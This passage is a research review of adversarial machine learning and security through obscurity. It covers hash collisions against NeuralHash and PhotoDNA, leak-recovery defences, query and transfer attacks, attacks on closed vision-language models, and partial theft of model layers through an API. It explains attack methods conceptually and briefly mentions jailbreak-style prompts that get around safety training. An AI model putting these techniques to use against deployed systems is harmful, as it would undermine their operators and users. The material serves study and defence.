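Apple later withdrew the plan but left NeuralHash on its devices, and has not said what it is now used for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, tested a copy taken from an iPhone. If NeuralHash's 96-bit hashes were spread evenly over all possible values, finding a collision would take about 2⁴⁸ calculations, or 281 trillion. With photos of faces, they found several collisions after 2¹⁶ calculations, or about 65,000. Apple reproduced their results and said it was looking into solutions.

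This method uses only the function's inputs and outputs, so hiding the network's design and parameters would not prevent it. An attacker who can run the function privately can hash as many images as they like. Apple could slow the attack by running the function only on its own servers and limiting queries, but it would then receive users' photos, including the non-matching ones that the system was designed to keep from Apple.

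Secrecy lasted longer for PhotoDNA, a hash function that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. It is also used to find CSAM, but it uses fixed image-processing steps rather than a trained network. Microsoft never published the algorithm, though working copies leaked. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) gave the first mathematical description of a function that produces the same outputs as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images, and identified several design weaknesses. According to CyberInsider, Microsoft confirmed that at least some of the paper's attacks work on the current version. Secrecy delayed this analysis for about 17 years, but it also delayed the discovery of flaws that Microsoft could have fixed. Hall and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to security through obscurity.

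### Why retraining is not enough

After a leak, the owner can train a new model and keep its parameters secret. But if the new model is trained on the same data, attackers can use the old one as a surrogate, and many attacks that work on it will also work on the new one. Training finds patterns in the data that separate the classes, including fragile ones that a small change to the input can reverse. Training again on the same data tends to find the same patterns, so the two models have similar boundaries between classes and make similar mistakes near them.

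*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) explains why the obvious ways to vary a model do little to prevent this. Neural networks trained on the same data tend to end up alike, even when they start from different random values or see the examples in a different order. These variations make no difference to a linear SVM, because the data alone determines the widest margin. Changing the architecture isn't guaranteed to help either, and only a few architectures may suit a difficult task.

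Collecting new data would help more, but it can be very slow. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, cite a collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion images that took 20 years to assemble. They therefore looked for a way to replace a leaked model without new data from the original task.

### Detecting attacks prepared on the leaked model

Shan and colleagues' system, Neo, adds images from an image generator to the training data, using a different set for each version of the model. The images are unrelated to the task, and each class gets its own kind, so a version might learn that certain unrelated objects also count as "cat". This changes how the model responds to unusual inputs but hardly changes how it responds to ordinary ones. Attacks prepared on leaked versions still fooled the next version 86.6% of the time on average.

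Neo therefore also filters inputs. An attacker adjusts an image until a leaked model is very confident in the wrong answer. The new model may give the same wrong answer, but it is usually less confident, because the attacker could not adjust the image to suit it. Neo runs every input through the new model and all the leaked ones, and calculates

Δ(x) = maxⱼ [ℓ(F(x), y) − ℓ(Fⱼ(x), y)]

Here F is the new model, the Fⱼ are the leaked ones and y is the class that F chooses. The loss ℓ is small when a model is confident in y. Neo flags x as an attack if Δ(x) exceeds a threshold. Shan and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of ordinary inputs exceeded it.

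After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks on each of four image tasks. Attackers with several leaked versions do better, because they can look for a change that fools all of them and isn't too closely fitted to any one. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photos in ten classes, the average Δ for attack images fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven.

Shan and colleagues counted a model as recovered if no more than 20% of attacks succeeded. By this measure, Neo recovered from an average of 7.1 to 10.9 leaks, depending on the task and the attack. Earlier methods of training models with different weaknesses recovered from fewer than two. Neo more easily detected attacks that made the leaked model more confident, so it did better against some attacks normally considered stronger.

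The extra training images lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.7 points. The filter has a larger drawback, because it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs. With no false alarms, Neo remained effective through only about four leaks on the task where it did worst. Neo also gets slower with each leak, and after seven, the time to classify an ImageNet photo rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds.

Shan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how Neo worked, had its image generator and held 10% of the original training data. Most of the attacks designed to get around the filter reduced the average number of leaks Neo survived by less than one. The most effective attack used a technique called unlearning to make new variants of the leaked models, which reduced the average on CIFAR-10 from 7.1 leaks to 5.4.

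These attackers lacked the new model's parameters, the extra images used to train it and most of the original training data. The extra images work somewhat like a cryptographic key, since the owner can publish the method and choose new images after a leak. But each leak makes the next version easier to attack.

### Choosing a replacement with different weaknesses

Ding and colleagues, who include several of Neo's designers, tried to stop attacks from transferring in the first place. They began with a linear SVM that separates two classes of points on a plane. Its attackable region, A, contains the points from one class that it wrongly assigns to the other. If an attacker has model 1 and the owner switches to model 2, the share of attacks that transfer is

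area(A₁ ∩ A₂) / area(A₁)

A single extra training point can tilt the boundary between the classes. If two models' boundaries tilt in opposite directions, their attackable regions may not overlap, and then no attack transfers. Randomly chosen points tilt both boundaries the same way half the time, so Ding and colleagues choose them deliberately. Attackers with more leaked models can still cover more of the space. In a worked example, the upper limit on the share of attacks that transfer rose from zero with two versions to 17% with four and about 40% with eight.

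For neural networks, the method follows the same idea:

1. The owner picks a class to protect and a point in the original network's internal feature space that lies away from that class's real examples.
2. The owner alters artificial images until the original network represents them close to that point, then labels them as the protected class.
3. The owner trains a new model on these images together with the original data, and repeats the process with other points to get 50 candidates.
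4. After a leak, the owner prepares attacks on all the leaked versions together and deploys the candidate that they fool least often.

Clean accuracy fell slightly on two tasks, from 92.1% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.9% to 98.6% on face recognition. On skin lesions it rose from 88.7% to 90.5%, probably because the extra images worked like data augmentation on a small dataset. Training 50 candidates takes much longer than training one model, and Ding and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet because of the computation required.

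The attackers could change each pixel value by up to 0.03 of the brightness range, slightly less than 8/255. They used every leaked version to prepare their attacks and submitted only images that had fooled at least one of those versions. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, with and without Neo's filter.

| Versions leaked | Attacks that succeed, no filter | Attacks that succeed, with filter |
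|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1% |
| 2 | 26% | 7% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% |
| 4 | 51% | 20% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 6 | 71% | 25% |
| 7 | 75% | 22% |

The new training method withstands one leak alone and four with the filter, by Shan and colleagues' 20% limit. After seven leaks, a more cautious attacker, who submits only images that fool every leaked version, succeeds 84% of the time without the filter and 28% with it.

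These figures also cover only one protected class out of ten, so they apply to attackers who want their images misclassified as that class. When three classes were protected instead of one, the success rate after seven leaks rose from 75% to 86% without the filter and from 22.5% to 27% with it.

Four leaks is fewer than the seven that Shan and colleagues reported for Neo on CIFAR-10, but Neo did much worse when Ding and colleagues tested it. After seven leaks, 56% of attacks got past Neo's filter and fooled the model, compared with 22.5% for Ding and colleagues' own method with the same filter. They do not explain why Neo did so much worse than in the original experiments. One possible reason is that Neo was designed to add extra images to every class, whereas the new test added them to only one. When Ding and colleagues added them to three classes, the success rate against Neo fell to 49%.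 Since the two sets of experiments disagree, seven leaks is an optimistic estimate for Neo.

Both schemes require the owner to notice each leak and run the replacement on a server that the attacker has not yet breached again. A model on users' devices does not meet the second requirement. Chrome regularly downloaded new versions of its phishing classifier, so an attacker with the browser received each replacement at the same time as other users. Replacing NeuralHash would be slower, because Apple distributes it only with the operating system, and child-safety organisations would have to recalculate the hashes of every image in the database. The attacker could then copy the new version from an updated phone.

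## Commercial models behind an interface: attacks through queries and substitute models

Google and Apple gave attackers a copy of their models by installing them on users' devices. A company can avoid this by keeping the model on its own servers. Customers then send inputs through an interface, usually for a fee, and receive labels, scores or text. Unless someone breaches the servers, nobody outside the company has the parameters. An attacker can still query the model to learn which changes to an input help the attack succeed, or develop the attack on a substitute model and then use it on the company's model.

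### Finding a direction from scores

A white-box attacker calculates the gradient, a list showing how quickly the model's error rises as each pixel value rises. An attacker who receives only scores can estimate the same list by trial. Let s(x) be the score that the model gives the correct class for image x, and let x + h·eᵢ be the same image with pixel value i raised by a small amount h. The slope for that value is then about

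[s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Once the attacker has the slopes, they nudge every value in the direction that lowers the model's score for the correct class, up if the slope is negative and down if it is positive. They then start again from the new image.

The attack is slow when done this way because each slope takes two queries. A CIFAR-10 photo has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, so measuring every slope once takes 6,144 queries. A photo of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size in ImageNet tests, needs about 300,000. Practical attacks save queries by changing many values at once in a random pattern and checking whether the score fell.

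Coarser scores make this harder. If the interface rounds scores to the nearest percentage point, a small change to the image will often leave the reported score the same. The attacker then has to try more changes, or larger ones, which give a less accurate estimate of the slope.

### Finding a direction from labels alone

When the interface returns only a label, that label changes only at the boundary between two classes, so the attacker has to find the boundary first. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues, 2021) describes attacks that do this by binary search, the repeated halving that Dang and colleagues used on PDFs. The attacker blends the original photo with an image that already gets the wrong answer, and ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the distance between the two images.

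At the boundary, tiny random changes can make the label right or wrong. The attacker tries many of them and compares those that produced the wrong label with those that did not. The average difference between the two groups points roughly straight across the boundary, which is the direction the gradient would have given. The attacker moves slightly in that direction, then searches again for a point on the boundary closer to the original photo. Each query shows only whether the label is wrong, so a reliable estimate takes many more queries than it would with scores.

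A rate limit can slow these attacks. If an attack needs 10,000 queries and the service allows each account 1,000 a day, the attacker has to wait ten days or open ten accounts, and pay for every query either way. That may be enough to protect a filter whose operator updates it every week, but not a model that stays the same for a year, especially if the attacker can reuse the altered image once it works. Mahmood and colleagues left pure query attacks out of their experiments because even slight random noise seems to disrupt such attacks.

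According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), transfer attacks are more popular than query attacks because they need no such queries and so arouse no suspicion.

### Why attacks transfer

For a transfer attack to work, a change that raises the surrogate's error must also raise the target's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of the effect carries over. They assumed that the change is small enough for the target's error to rise in a nearly straight line, and they limited the overall size of the change to ε. (The limit here applies to the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, rather than to each pixel separately.) The best change under this limit follows the surrogate's gradient exactly, and it raises the target's error by

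Δℓ ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos θ

Here g is the target's gradient, ‖g‖ is its length, and θ is the angle between g and the surrogate's gradient. A white-box attacker uses the target's own gradient, so θ is zero and cos θ is 1. If the surrogate's gradient is 60 degrees off, cos θ is 0.5 and the transfer attack has half the effect of the white-box attack. Even a modest match is far better than chance, because for a 784-pixel image a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04, positive or negative.

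In the formula, hiding the parameters lowers the attacker's cosine but does not change ‖g‖. Training that shortens the target's gradient weakens the white-box attack and the transfer attack by the same proportion, so it also narrows the gap between them. Hiding a model should therefore matter less once its owner has hardened it, at least for small changes.

Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten eights and nines. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on 5,900 others, and the attackers sent no queries. They used six types of classifier, including SVMs, random forests and small neural networks, and trained a simple version of each and a complex version, which can fit its training data more closely. To get the simple versions, they mostly increased regularisation, a training penalty on large parameters.

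Pairs of models with better-aligned gradients produced more similar attacks, and the attacks transferred better. Simple surrogates also worked better on average than complex ones. A complex model's error rises and falls irregularly as the input changes, in ways that depend on its training examples. An attack can exploit one of these irregularities, which another model may not share. A simple model's error changes more smoothly and varies less from one training set to another. This smoothness also made simple models harder to attack, because their gradients were smaller.

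Surrogates trained on 1,180 images, a fifth of the attacker's set, worked about as well as those trained on the full set. Demontis and colleagues conclude that someone with a small amount of similar data can attack most classifiers with "almost no knowledge of the model" and no queries. But telling eights from nines is an easy task that a model can learn from few examples.

They repeated the test on Android apps, describing each app by 5,000 features, such as the permissions it requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any. The main findings held, except that random forests resisted the attacks much better than they had with digits. An attack on a digit changes almost every pixel slightly, and a decision tree can be sensitive to very slight changes. One tree labelled an image an eight if a certain pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to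 1, so raising that pixel from 0 to 0.028 changed the label. Adding 30 features to an app is unlikely to affect every tree in the forest.

An attacker cannot calculate θ without the target's gradient, so must choose a surrogate without knowing how well it matches the target. The attacker can improve the match by collecting more of the target's training data or by having the target label the surrogate's training examples.

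### Nine defences and an attacker with part of the training data

Mahmood and colleagues measured how much both of these help. They trained image classifiers with nine published defences, and one with none, then attacked them all in the same way. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 of the brightness range, or about 13/255. The attacker never had the parameters, but had 1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the 50,000 training images. The attacker replaced the original labels with the target's predictions and trained a surrogate on the result. The attacker could also create new images and query the target for their labels.

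Using figures from the study's preprint, *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the table shows accuracy under the attack that worked best on the undefended model.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacker has 1% of the data | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 79% | 60% | 43% | 26% |
| Several networks trained to make different predictions | 94% | 73% | 41% | 23% | 15% |
| Error-correcting codes in place of class labels | 89% | 93% | 41% | 28% | 23% |
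| A different activation function (k-WTA) | 87% | 78% | 34% | 19% | 14% |
| Random resizing, with many copies of each image | 83% | 80% | 49% | 31% | 25% |
| A network that compresses and rebuilds the image | 88% | 90% | 68% | 36% | 34% |
| Modified JPEG compression | 71% | 76% | 45% | 42% | 40% |
| One random transformation of the image | 86% | 90% | 69% | 48% | 40% |
| A statistical test for tampering (Odds) | 71% | 90% | 76% | 61% | 58% |
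| Eight networks that must all agree (BUZz-8) | 76% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

Some figures in the third column exceed the clean accuracy, probably because the researchers attacked only images that the undefended model had classified correctly. Odds and BUZz-8 can also reject an image as tampered, which counts as a failed attack.

Hiding 99% of the training data from the attacker raised the undefended model's accuracy under attack from 26% to 79%, a gain of 53 points. When the attacker had all the data, seven of the nine defences raised accuracy by less than 25 points, whichever attack method the researchers used.

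The 53 points probably overstate what an owner could expect, because an attacker with 1% of the data had just 500 photos, could not collect similar ones elsewhere, and had to train a small network from scratch. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier task that uses small greyscale pictures of clothing, the benefit also shrank quickly as the attacker got more data. The undefended model's accuracy under attack was 48% when the attacker had 1% of the data, 14% with a quarter and 11% with all of it, so hiding three-quarters of the data gained the owner only about 2 points.

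The table also shows that a weak test can make a defence look good. The error-correcting codes raised accuracy by 14 points against the attacker with 500 photos, but lowered it by 18 against one with a quarter of the data. The k-WTA defence did worse than no defence at every level of attacker knowledge. It disrupts the gradients that a white-box attacker calculates, but an attacker with a surrogate does not need the target's gradients. Mahmood and colleagues attribute the small differences to slightly lower clean accuracy, but this hardly explains the 26-point gap against the attacker with a quarter of the data.

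Mahmood and colleagues also tested an attacker who had all the training images with their original labels but could not query the target. Accuracy under this attack was 38% for the undefended model and 39% for k-WTA, compared with 26% and 14% when the attacker could query the target for labels. Blocking queries therefore raised accuracy by about 12 points for the undefended model and 25 for k-WTA. It did not help BUZz-8, whose accuracy was 89% without queries and 93% with them. BUZz-8 rejects many of the attacker's images, and Mahmood and colleagues suspect that this left the attacker with too few labelled examples to train a good surrogate. An attacker who noticed this could use the original labels instead, so 89% is a better estimate of BUZz-8's resistance.

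BUZz-8 was still the strongest defence by far, but it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. It also relies on secrecy, because each of its eight networks applies its own fixed, secret transformation to the image before classifying it. Mahmood and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the transformations, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from hiding them and how much from requiring eight networks to agree. They also left out adversarial training, because they wanted to measure each defence on its own.

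All these figures are for attackers who would accept any wrong answer. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong class, the undefended model classified 78% of the images correctly, even though the attacker had all the training data and could send queries. An image altered to fool a surrogate may also fool the target, but into a different wrong class.

### Four commercial vision services

Experiments like these give the attacker an unusually good idea of the target. A commercial service may use a much larger model with private training data and its own list of labels. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer attacks on image-recognition services from Google, Amazon (AWS), Baidu and Alibaba. The two tasks were recognising objects and classifying people in photos as male or female, which Google did not offer. For each task, the researchers combined different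 surrogates, training methods and attack algorithms in 180 ways and applied each combination to 200 photos, which gave 36,000 altered images.

Deciding whether an attack had worked was difficult because a service may return several labels for the same photo, such as "sports", "sphere" and "baseball", each with its own confidence score. The researchers listed by hand the labels that would count as correct for each of ten kinds of object. They ignored labels with low confidence and counted an image as misclassified if no correct label remained. They also checked whether the service returned the same wrong label as the surrogate. A service could return that label alongside a correct one, so the second figure in the table can be higher than the first.

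| Service | Misclassified, average of all attacks | Given the surrogate's wrong label | Misclassified after random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

The averages show roughly what an inexperienced attacker could expect when choosing a method at random. A skilled attacker would do better, because the choice of algorithm made a large difference. On the male-or-female task, the averages ranged from 3% to 12%. Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by these results, because they used only ten kinds of object and matched the labels by hand.

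The last column of the table comes from a separate test. The researchers randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the common limit of 8/255, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns per photo until one fooled the surrogate. This method used no gradients, yet it beat many of the standard attacks with the same limit on each pixel. The result suggests that some of the services' errors came from sensitivity to noise rather than from weaknesses they shared with the surrogate. Hiding the model does little to prevent such errors.

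Some of the lab findings did not hold for the commercial services. Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple surrogates, but their most complex neural network had only two hidden layers. A model that small classified only about 15% of the object photos correctly, too few to be useful as a surrogate. Among larger networks, the simplest was not always the best. Networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well as surrogates for object recognition. In another family of networks, the 16-layer version beat those with 11, 13 and 19 layers by about 8 points. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mao and colleagues measured complexity by counting layers and parameters, while Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation.

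More accurate surrogates did not always help either. Pretraining the surrogate on a large public dataset made it about 5 points more accurate on object photos. Attacks built on it then transferred better when the aim was a particular wrong label, but slightly worse when any wrong label would do. Mao and colleagues conclude that no single measure captures how similar a surrogate is to its target. The algorithms that work best in white-box attacks transferred poorly, and a single large step along the gradient did better than many small ones. An attack that fits the image too closely to the surrogate may exploit details that the target does not share. Shan and colleagues' Neo system uses this same weakness to detect attacks after a leak.

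Outsiders cannot calculate how much secrecy protects these services, because they cannot run the white-box attack for comparison. The attack success rates of 6% to 23% are lower than in lab tests. The hidden parameters may explain this, but so may the private training data, the different labels or the choice of average rather than best attacks.

### Closed vision-language models in 2026

Newer commercial models can answer questions about an image in ordinary text. These vision-language models use a network called an image encoder to turn the picture into a list of numbers, which they pass to a language model. Many use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP is public, so an attacker can use it as a natural substitute for the system's image encoder, even if the company never says which encoder it uses.

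In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images so that each would seem to show the content of a different, chosen image. They prepared the changes on five open models and let each pixel value change by up to 16/255, twice the common limit. They asked each closed model to describe the altered image and the chosen one in up to 25 words each. GPT-4o rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success.

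The table compares their attack with the best earlier one for each model. They tested the last five models in August 2026.

| Closed model | Best earlier attack | Jia and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 68% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25% | 56% |
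| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71% | 81% |

These rates are much higher than those Mao and colleagues found, even though the attackers wanted a particular wrong answer, which is normally harder to get. The two studies are not directly comparable, because a free-form description can count as a match without naming the target exactly.

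A low success rate may reflect a weak attack rather than the protection secrecy provides. The best earlier attack fooled GPT-5.6 Luna 25% of the time, while the new attack fooled it 56% of the time with the same images, the same budget and no additional knowledge of the model. Anyone who had attributed the older attack's failures to secrecy would have overestimated the benefit of secrecy by at least 31 percentage points.

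Attacks can also become less effective as companies release new models. A 2025 paper introduced a method called M-Attack, and its title claimed an "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, according to the references of *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026). When Jia and colleagues ran M-Attack on the first six models in the table, its success rate ranged from 22% on GPT-5.4 to 54% on Claude Opus 4.8. The test conditions may have differed, so the newer models may not account for the whole drop. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports a similar trend for attacks that alter both a picture and its caption, which small GPT-5 models resisted better than small GPT-4.1 models.

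Newer models are not always harder to fool. The new attack worked less well on the three GPT-5.6 models than on GPT-5.5, and less well on Claude Opus 5 than on Opus 4.8, but slightly better on Gemini 3.7 Flash than on Gemini 3.5 Flash. These comparisons do not show why the results changed. A company might have trained its model on altered images, changed the encoder or started resizing images differently, and any of these could make the target less like the surrogates.

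*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) also finds that direct transfer works less well on commercial models than on open ones, and attributes this to the wider gap between surrogate and target. The difference was modest in Jia and colleagues' tests, where the attack succeeded 86% of the time on average against six open vision-language models and 75% against the first six closed ones. They attacked the open models by transfer too, without using their parameters, so the 11-point difference does not measure the benefit of keeping parameters secret. One of the surrogates also came from the same family as two of the open targets, which probably made those targets easier to fool.

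Filtering the images gave some protection. Jia and colleagues tried six filters on a smaller set of 100 image pairs, where the attack succeeded 85.5% of the time without a filter. JPEG compression reduced the success rate to 80%, a filter that smooths each pixel using its neighbours reduced it to 60.5%, and the best filter, DISCO, a network designed to remove tampering, reduced it to 59%. A 27-point drop is substantial, but the attackers had not prepared their images with the filters in mind. Jia and colleagues also do not report how much the filters reduce a model's accuracy on ordinary images.

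Altered images can also fool the consumer versions of these products. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from the normal browser interfaces of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three described an altered photo of a pizza as a scene with elephants. The examples were selected, so they show that the attack can succeed but not how often.

Text attacks can also transfer to closed chatbots. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a survey, lists several papers on prompts that get around the safety training of both open and closed models.

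### Recovering part of a model through its interface

An attacker can also use the interface to recover part of the model itself. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to language models that OpenAI sold access to. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its last layer, the embedding projection layer, converts an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI had not published the length of this internal list, called the hidden dimension, which is a basic feature of the model's design.

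The scores reveal the length of the model's internal list of numbers. If the list has 1,024 numbers, the tens of thousands of scores can vary in only 1,024 independent ways, and someone who collects enough scores can detect this pattern.

| OpenAI model | What the researchers recovered | Query cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | Hidden dimension (1,024) and the whole last layer | Under $20 |
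| babbage | Hidden dimension (2,048) and the whole last layer | Under $20 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Hidden dimension | Under $2,000 (estimate) |

They recovered the layer "up to symmetries", meaning that their version may differ from the original by a mathematical transformation that doesn't affect the model's output. According to the paper, this was the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial information of this kind from a commercial language model. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) adds that other researchers had recovered some hidden prompts and the method a model uses to pick its next token. It describes all of these as isolated components.

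An attacker who has the last layer still lacks white-box access, because calculating how a change to the input affects the output also requires the parameters of all the earlier layers, which these attacks did not recover. The owner's direct loss is secrecy about the design. Knowing the design could still help with a transfer attack, since Oh and colleagues found that attacks on image classifiers work better when the attacker knows the target's architecture.

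## 181 image classifiers: hiding whether a model has been hardened

A company that keeps its model's parameters on its own servers may still announce that it has hardened the model against evasion attacks. Customers may want to know this, but so would an attacker choosing a surrogate. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how much this fact helps an attacker who can neither see the parameters nor query the model. They ran nine transfer attacks across 181 public image classifiers, then used game theory to work out when a defender should run a hardened model rather than an ordinary one. Hiding the choice raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point at most, far less than hardening did.

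### Attacks work better when the surrogate matches the target

The models classify photos from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The hardened ones came from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks models by how well they resist white-box attacks. Fenaux and colleagues used 18 models as surrogates and the other 163 as targets, of which 80 were ordinary and 83 hardened. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, and an attack succeeded if the target gave any wrong answer.

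The table shows the share of photos that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks. The last column also averages over three hardened surrogates per dataset, those with the highest, median and lowest resistance to a white-box attack.

| Targets | No attack | Attacks from ordinary surrogates | Attacks from hardened surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
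| CIFAR-10, hardened | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, hardened | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Fenaux and colleagues call these figures "accuracy degradation", which is misleading because they are error rates that include the models' mistakes on unaltered photos. Hardened ImageNet models got 30.0% of photos wrong when the attacker used an ordinary surrogate and 28.3% wrong with no attack, so the attacks added only 1.7 percentage points.

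In every row, the attacker did better with a surrogate of the same kind as the target, hardened or ordinary. A wrong guess weakened the attack more when the target was ordinary. On CIFAR-10, using a hardened surrogate against ordinary targets cut the added errors from 71.4 points to 19.3, while using an ordinary surrogate against hardened targets cut them from 8.1 points to 2.5.

Some attacks did not follow this pattern. Two of the weakest, BIA and SSAH, did slightly better against hardened ImageNet models when they started from an ordinary surrogate. Another attack, LGV, worked well against ordinary CIFAR-10 models even with most of the hardened surrogates. LGV keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate before attacking it, and Fenaux and colleagues suspect that this undoes the hardening.

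The attacker does not need a particular hardened model as a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues ranked the hardened CIFAR-10 models by white-box accuracy, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking and used each to attack the others. A surrogate's white-box accuracy had no consistent relationship with how well its attacks transferred, though ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

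*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) had already reported the same pattern on ImageNet, also with a budget of 4/255. Attacks on an ordinary network succeeded 35 percentage points more often with ordinary surrogates than with hardened ones, while attacks on hardened models succeeded 6 points more often with hardened surrogates. Even so, the best attack on the strongest hardened model tested succeeded only 12.55% of the time.

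### Why hardened models share weaknesses

Ordinary models rely on fragile patterns such as fine textures. Hardening makes these patterns unreliable, so the model learns to depend on larger shapes. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared an ordinary and a hardened version of the same network on a photo of an ostrich. The ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background, while the hardened version relied on the head, body and legs.

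An attack on an ordinary surrogate therefore mostly disturbs details that a hardened target ignores. An attack on a hardened surrogate tries to change the larger shapes, but a small perturbation cannot change these much, and it probably leaves intact many of the details that an ordinary target uses.

The models' gradients fit this explanation. In Demontis and colleagues' formula, a transfer attack weakens as the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's grows. Djilani and colleagues compared gradients on 1,000 ImageNet photos and found that those of hardened targets aligned better with those of hardened surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that CIFAR-10 networks with different architectures also become insensitive to many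 of the same image changes after adversarial training.

Against a hardened model, a surrogate that is also hardened can work better than one with the same architecture. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, attacked a hardened ResNet-50, a common image network, by taking repeated steps along the surrogate's gradient. Attacks prepared on an ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded 0.4% of the time, while those prepared on hardened networks with three other architectures succeeded about 7% of the time.

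### Tests that used only ordinary surrogates

Many earlier studies of transfer attacks used only ordinary surrogates, which made hardened models look safer than they are. Fenaux and colleagues estimated this error by letting the attacker choose the best of the nine attacks, first with only ordinary surrogates and then with ordinary or hardened ones.

On CIFAR-10, the best attack from an ordinary surrogate raised the hardened models' error rate from 12.28% to 16.89%, while the best attack from a hardened surrogate raised it to 29.47%. The hardened surrogate therefore added 3.73 times as many errors (17.19 percentage points compared with 4.61). On ImageNet, it added 2.15 times as many. These ratios exclude mistakes the models make without an attack, which the "accuracy degradation" figures include. The total error rate was only 1.7 times as high with the hardened surrogate on CIFAR-10 and 1.1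 times as high on ImageNet.

An owner who tested a hardened CIFAR-10 model only against attacks built on ordinary surrogate models would have overestimated its accuracy under attack by 12.58 points, and might have mistaken the difference for a benefit of secrecy.

### The game on ImageNet

Suppose an operator can run either an ordinary or a hardened ImageNet model. The attacker must choose whether to prepare the attack on an ordinary or a hardened surrogate. The attack, VNI-FGSM, takes repeated steps along the surrogate's gradient and adjusts each step using gradients from the one before. Fenaux and colleagues treat the two choices as a zero-sum game over the target's error rate, which the attacker wants to be high and the operator wants to be low.

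| Photos misclassified | Operator runs an ordinary model | Operator runs a hardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an ordinary surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Attacker uses a hardened surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the operator's choice of model is public, the attacker chooses an attack to match it. An ordinary model then gets 58.16% of photos wrong and a hardened one 36.41%, so the hardened model is the better choice.

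The operator can do slightly better if the choice is secret. An attacker who expects a hardened model will use a hardened surrogate, and an ordinary model makes fewer mistakes against that surrogate (34.84%) than a hardened model does (36.41%). But if the operator always ran the ordinary model, the attacker would switch surrogates and push the error rate to 58.16%, so the solution is to choose between the two models at random.

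Let q be the probability that the operator runs the ordinary model. The expected error rate is then

- with an ordinary surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q
- with a hardened surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

The attacker will pick whichever surrogate gives the higher figure. Raising q increases the first figure and lowers the second, so the higher of the two is as low as possible when they are equal:

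30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

q = 6.40 / 29.72 = 0.2153

The operator should run the ordinary model 21.53% of the time. Putting this value into either formula gives an error rate of 36.07%. By the same calculation, the attacker should use an ordinary surrogate 5.28% of the time and a hardened one otherwise. Neither side can then do better by changing only its own strategy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

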